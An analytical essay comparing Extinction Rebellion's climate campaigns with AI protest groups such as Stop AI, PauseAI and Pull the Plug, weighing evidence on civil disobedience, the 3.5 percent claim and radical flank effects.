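The Big Ask is a more encouraging precedent. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after that campaign began, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. But refusing would have been politically risky for ministers, because about 200,000 people had written to their MPs, more than 100 organisations had joined the coalition, and David Cameron, then leader of the opposition, also wanted a bill. Eventually, 64 percent of MPs signed the parliamentary motion for it, while ControlAI has the support of about 7 percent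 for a much vaguer request.

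## Extinction Rebellion and Stop AI

Extinction Rebellion (XR), a climate group launched in Britain in 2018, and Stop AI, founded in California in 2024, both warn of extinction and deliberately break the law to get attention. XR blocked parts of central London for eleven days in April 2019, and police arrested more than 1,100 people. Stop AI is far smaller, and in its best-known protest, activists chained shut the front door of one office. XR gave up public disruption as its main tactic in 2023, and in December 2026 it joined a London march about the harms AI already causes.

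### How Extinction Rebellion began

Extinction Rebellion's founders included Roger Hallam, a former organic farmer who was researching civil disobedience at King's College London, and Gail Bradbrook, a scientist turned campaigner. They launched the group in Parliament Square on 31 October 2018 in front of about 1,500 people. A few weeks later, thousands of supporters blocked five bridges over the Thames.

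Extinction Rebellion made three demands. It wanted the government to tell the truth by declaring a climate and ecological emergency, to halt the loss of species and cut net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2025, and to set up a citizens' assembly and follow its decisions on the climate. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people chosen by lot who hear from experts. Meeting the 2025 deadline would have meant replacing almost every car, boiler and gas power station in the country in about six years, and few energy experts thought that possible.

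XR spread abroad almost at once. Common Dreams (2018) reported that XR had started with ten members and reached an estimated 35 countries by that December. Anyone who accepted its ten principles, which include nonviolence, could organise a protest in its name without asking permission. This made it easy to start a group in a new country, but it also meant that nobody could stop an ill-judged protest. In October 2019 a few protesters climbed onto a London Underground train in the morning rush hour, although many members had objected to the plan, and angry commuters dragged one of them off the roof. In the United States, some activists disliked a fourth demand, about justice for the most vulnerable people, and founded a rival group that left it out. PauseAI's charter and brand licence are meant to prevent both problems.

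XR raised much of its money from small donations, but it also had rich backers. The hedge fund manager Christopher Hohn gave £50,000, and the charity he founded gave another £150,000.

### The 3.5 percent claim

XR's principles include a target of mobilising 3.5 percent of the population, which in Britain was about 2.3 million people. In late 2018 one activist told the press that XR was changing its structure to hold "up to two million".

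The 3.5 percent figure comes from the American political scientist Erica Chenoweth. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. About 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 percent of the violent ones. In a 2013 talk Chenoweth added that no campaign in the data had failed once 3.5 percent of the population took an active part. One campaign that reached that level was the 1986 revolt that drove Ferdinand Marcos from power in the Philippines.

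Chenoweth has since qualified the claim. A 2020 update with more campaigns found 18 that had passed the threshold. Two of them failed, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain after 2011. That is a success rate of 89 percent, but with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be as low as 65 percent. Chenoweth also stressed that the threshold describes past campaigns and isn't a prescription for future ones, and that most successful campaigns never came near it.

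The bigger problem is that those campaigns all tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or break away from a state. Kyle Matthews argued in the journal *Interface* in 2020 that XR had misused the research by applying it to policy in a liberal democracy. A dictator can fall in a day if soldiers refuse to shoot, but cutting emissions to zero takes thousands of decisions over decades. People also learn more from a huge crowd under a dictatorship, where nobody can vote freely and each person may not know how many others are angry. In a democracy, politicians already have a fair idea of public anger from polls and elections, and the rest of the public can easily outvote 3.5 percent.

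Crowds may be a result of a movement's success as well as a cause of it, since more people dare to join when a regime already looks weak.

The 1983 march in The Hague against new American missiles is a rare case of a policy campaign that reached the threshold. Half a million people marched, about 3.5 percent of the Dutch population of 14.4 million. The march probably helped to delay the government's decision, but in 1985 the government agreed to take the missiles. They never arrived, because the superpowers' 1987 treaty abolished them first.

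### April 2019 and the climate emergency

From 15 April 2019, XR occupied Waterloo Bridge, Oxford Circus, Marble Arch and Parliament Square. Hallam believed mass arrests would put the authorities in a dilemma. Police could leave the roads blocked or fill their cells with pensioners and teachers, and he thought either choice would keep the climate in the news.

On 1 May, less than a week after Extinction Rebellion's occupation ended, the House of Commons approved a Labour motion declaring "an environment and climate emergency". By June, 27 percent of Britons told the pollster YouGov that the environment was one of the country's three most important issues, a record at the time.

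XR had a strong claim to have influenced Parliament's declaration of a climate emergency, since this was the group's first demand and MPs had hardly discussed the idea a year earlier. But Greta Thunberg's school strikes and a David Attenborough documentary reached the public in the same weeks. The motion also passed without a formal vote and did not require the government to act.

In June, Parliament passed a law committing Britain to net zero emissions by 2050. XR can take less credit for that, because ministers had asked their official advisers about a tougher target two weeks before XR's launch, though the protests may have made the law easier to pass. The third demand was also only partly met. Six parliamentary committees organised a citizens' assembly, but its 108 members could only advise, and they were asked how to reach net zero by 2050, not 2025.

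*The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* credits XR and similar groups with much of governments' recent response to climate change, and argues that AI campaigners should consider those groups' methods. The post also warns that campaigners can't simply copy a tactic from one movement to another. The British timetable gives another reason for caution, since a government can already be preparing a measure that it announces after a protest.

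### Scientists who risked arrest

Nearly 100 academics endorsed Extinction Rebellion in a letter to the *Guardian* just before its launch. About 100 people from many countries signed a second letter that December, calling on citizens to "rise up". They included Noam Chomsky, Naomi Klein and the ecologist William Ripple, who had organised the second scientists' warning on the environment. Few of the others were climate scientists, and the list included psychotherapists, philosophers, a novelist, a fashion model and several Ghanaian chiefs.

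The signatories wrote that 200 species die out every day. Biologists have documented fewer than a thousand extinctions since 1500. They have certainly missed most, but the figure of 200 a day is an extrapolation that many would dispute. The word "extinction" in XR's name covers both these species and humanity, so a supporter can agree with the group without believing that humans will die out. Hallam told the BBC in 2019 that climate change would kill six billion people this century, a number that climate scientists did not support.

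In October 2019 about 400 scientists endorsed mass civil disobedience, and a group of them in white lab coats read their declaration aloud outside London's Science Museum. In April 2022 scientists glued themselves to the British business ministry, and the NASA climate scientist Peter Kalmus chained himself to a bank's door in Los Angeles. Police arrested Kalmus and several of the London protesters.

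In Tilly's terms, a laureate's signature shows worthiness and an arrest shows commitment. An arrest is much harder to dismiss as a favour to a friend, but it is evidence only of how worried the scientist is. Kalmus knows far more than most people about the climate, but he does not necessarily know more about whether chaining oneself to a bank will change energy policy.

### The turn away from roadblocks

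On 1 January 2023, in a statement headed "We Quit", XR announced that it would stop using public disruption as its main tactic and put "attendance over arrest and relationships over roadblocks". That April it held a four-day protest at Westminster called the Big One, supported by about 200 other organisations. XR claimed more than 60,000 participants, short of its target of 100,000. By that count, less than 0.1% of the UK population took part. The government made no concessions.

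So after 2019 neither method got XR what it asked for. By 2023 Parliament had also passed tougher laws against disruptive protest. In 2024 a judge sentenced Hallam to five years in prison, later cut to four, for helping to plan a blockade of the M25, the motorway around London. Hallam had by then moved on to Just Stop Oil, a newer group that wanted an end to new oil and gas licences.

Just Stop Oil announced in 2025 that it was ending its disruptive protests, but it was blocking traffic outside Parliament again in September 2026, according to Socialist Worker's *Just Stop Oil returns, data centre campaign hots up* (2026). Extinction Rebellion (XR) has relied more on marches. That same month, XR supporters banged pots as they marched through London behind a giant casserole to demand that the government publish its full assessment of how environmental damage threatens national security (Extinction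 Rebellion, 2026).

### Stop AI and the chained door

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI after falling out with PauseAI, which requires its volunteers to obey the law. They wanted to commit civil disobedience, and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman, "I kicked them out" (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). A press release from Stop AI (2025) names a third co-founder, Derek Allen, and advertises a protest with the slogan "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" The group wants a permanent global ban on superintelligence rather than a pause.

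On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*, police told them they could carry on protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. When they refused, officers cited them and cut the chain.

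Wynd Kaufmyn, then 68, became the first member to stand trial in the city. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that her lawyer planned a necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. A member of the defence team had also served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena on stage during a public interview, but a court quashed it.

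Necessity is difficult for a group like this to argue, because a defendant usually has to show that the harm was imminent and that the crime could reasonably be expected to prevent it. Padlocking one door wouldn't prevent extinction. Juries sometimes sympathise. In 2021 a London jury acquitted six XR protesters who had damaged Shell's headquarters, although the judge had said that five of them had no defence in law. The San Francisco jury, however, convicted Kaufmyn on all four charges, according to *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (Local News Matters, June 2026).

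Kaufmyn received a 14-day jail sentence, with about a week left to serve after credit for time already served, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). The headline's claim that she was the first is doubtful, because Reichstadter had spent time in the county jail the previous December for allegedly breaking a court order to stay away from OpenAI.

Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail and had said she would accept it if it helped to spread the message. The press showed little interest at first. About 20 members came to the press conference before her trial, but the only reporter there was from Gazetteer SF, a local news outlet. One speaker was David Krueger, who now runs a non-profit called Evitable. In 2023 he had suggested the one-sentence statement on extinction that made headlines around the world.

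### The alarm at OpenAI

On Friday 21 November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors. A caller had told police that Kirchner was threatening to kill people at the company's offices, and he may have bought weapons, according to police radio. WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reports that hours earlier he had announced he was no longer part of Stop AI.

According to Stop AI's statement, Kirchner had assaulted another member who refused him access to the group's money earlier that week, and had renounced nonviolence. The group said the others kept him away from the funds, expelled him and told the police they were worried about AI developers' safety. They met him later on the day of the assault, when he accepted responsibility, and they didn't think he was an immediate threat. On the Friday morning they found his home unlocked and empty, and warned the security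 teams of the major AI companies. Nobody was hurt at OpenAI. Kirchner was still missing the following April, when Kaufmyn asked him over a livestream at the time of her trial to get in touch.

The group acted responsibly once it saw the danger, but its statement was less careful. It ended with a message to Kirchner that included the lines "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win", which one reader found badly out of place on a day when hundreds of people had feared being attacked. The episode also shows the limits of a pledge of nonviolence, since the man who gave it up was a founder of the group. Kaufmyn said "He had the weight of the world on his shoulders", in a passage that *Some key events described in the Atlantic article* reproduces.

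In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's home. The 20-year-old suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, had joined Stop AI's public forum months earlier and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He was told firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of both Stop AI and PauseAI, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even without a call to violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought protest groups should not be blamed for such acts merely because they exist, and warned that ignoring people's concerns can also cause resentment.

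Groups that warn of extinction could both inspire violence and prevent it. Someone who believes that a company will soon kill everyone has an obvious, terrible argument for violence, and a group that spreads this belief has a duty to answer that argument. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, says peaceful protest gives people "something other than violence to do". That is plausible, but two alarming cases can't show whether such groups prevent more violence than they inspire.

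### Hunger strikes and walkouts

In September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, admit the danger of extinction and call for an end to the technology's development. He stopped after 30 days without a reply, saying his body was beginning to shut down. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, and Denys Sheremet held a similar strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi stopped after about a week on medical grounds. The strikes were personal protests that neither Stop AI nor PauseAI ran. Reichstadter's relationship to Stop AI is unclear. The group said in April 2026 that it had removed him in 2025, but he spoke at Kaufmyn's press conference, and Gazetteer SF described him as affiliated with the group.

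A hunger strike puts pressure on an opponent who would be blamed for a death, but Amodei had no legal power over Reichstadter and could reasonably say that Reichstadter was free to eat. Amodei called for a slowdown a year later, but by then his company's staff were publicly warning of extinction, and their warnings are a much more likely reason than the strike.

Other groups also organised many of the American street protests of autumn 2026. Stop the AI Race held a rally outside a San Francisco technology conference on 17 September that drew about two dozen people (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). Irreplaceable, a non-profit founded that August by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national trade unions, organised the "Freeze AI Now" walkout on 20 October. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports rallies in 50 American cities and college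 campuses, including one outside OpenAI where about two dozen people carried signs such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Irreplaceable wants Congress to regulate AI and presents itself as a voice for people's "anxiety and anger", a far wider cause than extinction.

Stop AI has moved in the same direction. Kirchner complained early on that life would be "not worth living" if AI took over scientific discovery and people's jobs, so the group never talked only about death. By the time it announced a march in six cities for 14 November 2026, its demands went well beyond extinction. Stanners (2026), in *Thousands march to stop AI data centres*, reports that more than 6,000 people marched in Edinburgh on the same day against AI data centres planned for Scotland. Her organisation, Friends of the Earth Scotland, campaigns against the data centres, so the figure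 may be too high, but even half that number would exceed any march in Britain about extinction from AI.

### Does disruption help the moderates?

Researchers have tested whether disruptive groups help moderate ones, which is known as a radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Everyone read about the same moderate group, but some also read about a radical group in the same movement. The moderate group won more support when the radical one used extreme tactics, such as destroying property. A radical agenda without such tactics did not have this effect. The moderates seemed less extreme by comparison, so participants identified with them more.

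Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found in six earlier experiments that extreme protests reduce support for the movement that uses them. The two results are consistent if people turn against the disruptive group and towards the more moderate one. But participants in experiments read a clear description of each group and answer straight away, while voters may never learn that there are two groups.

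In November 2022, Just Stop Oil supporters climbed gantries over the M25 and stopped traffic on several days. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) used the protest as a test outside the laboratory, comparing YouGov surveys of about 1,400 people from before and after that week. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group that took no part, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were also more likely to have warmed to Friends of the Earth. The researchers found no sign that the blockade had changed support for climate policies.

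This is some of the best evidence for a positive effect, but the change was only 2.6 points and the survey had no comparison group of people who missed the protests. The annual UN climate conference was also under way that week and could have improved people's opinions of environmental groups. Liking Friends of the Earth slightly more also doesn't show that people would vote differently.

Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) found that an armed group fighting alongside a nonviolent campaign did not generally help the campaign win, and that armed groups tended to coincide with lower public participation. The campaigns were mostly struggles against governments, but the link with participation matters to any group that wants many people to take part.

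The positive results depended on people having heard of the radical group and being able to tell it apart from other groups, and Stop AI lacks both advantages. Nearly everyone in Britain had heard of Just Stop Oil, whereas Stop AI struggles to get a reporter to attend a press conference. After the attack on Altman's home, Elmore arrived in Washington to meet members of Congress and had to answer questions about a man she had never met. The more radical fringe hurt PauseAI US, at least that week.

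### The March Against the Machines

Pull the Plug has taken more from XR than Stop AI has. Transformer reports that Frieda Lurken, an XR co-founder, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, set it up in late 2025. Pull the Plug's *About Us* describes a nonviolent movement that is "not anti-AI" and wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. This applies XR's third demand to AI. If ministers refuse, the group promises to hold an assembly itself. The demand is about who decides AI policy, and an assembly might well decide that Britain should build more AI. Someone who is sure that superintelligence will kill everyone could not safely leave the question to it.

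Extinction Rebellion (XR) supported the London march that Pull the Plug and PauseAI held in February 2026. XR's *March Against the Machines* (2026) argued afterwards that switching chatbots was pointless, because all the big AI companies had defence contracts and none depended on individual subscriptions.

On 5 December hundreds of people walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Kumar (2026), in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, lists XR among the participants, while Mills calls XR a joint organiser. *March Against The Machines* (2026), an invitation from Green Christian, a religious environmental group that backed the march, names only Pull the Plug. Police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon, in sharp contrast to XR's occupation of the same part of London in 2019.

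The speakers talked about jobs, housing and corporate power. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026) reports that 35 people had come by coach from north Devon, where a company wants to build a huge data centre near Great Torrington. One of them, a farmer and local councillor, wanted to stop the data centre and was worried about how much water it would use after a summer of drought, a more specific concern than human extinction.
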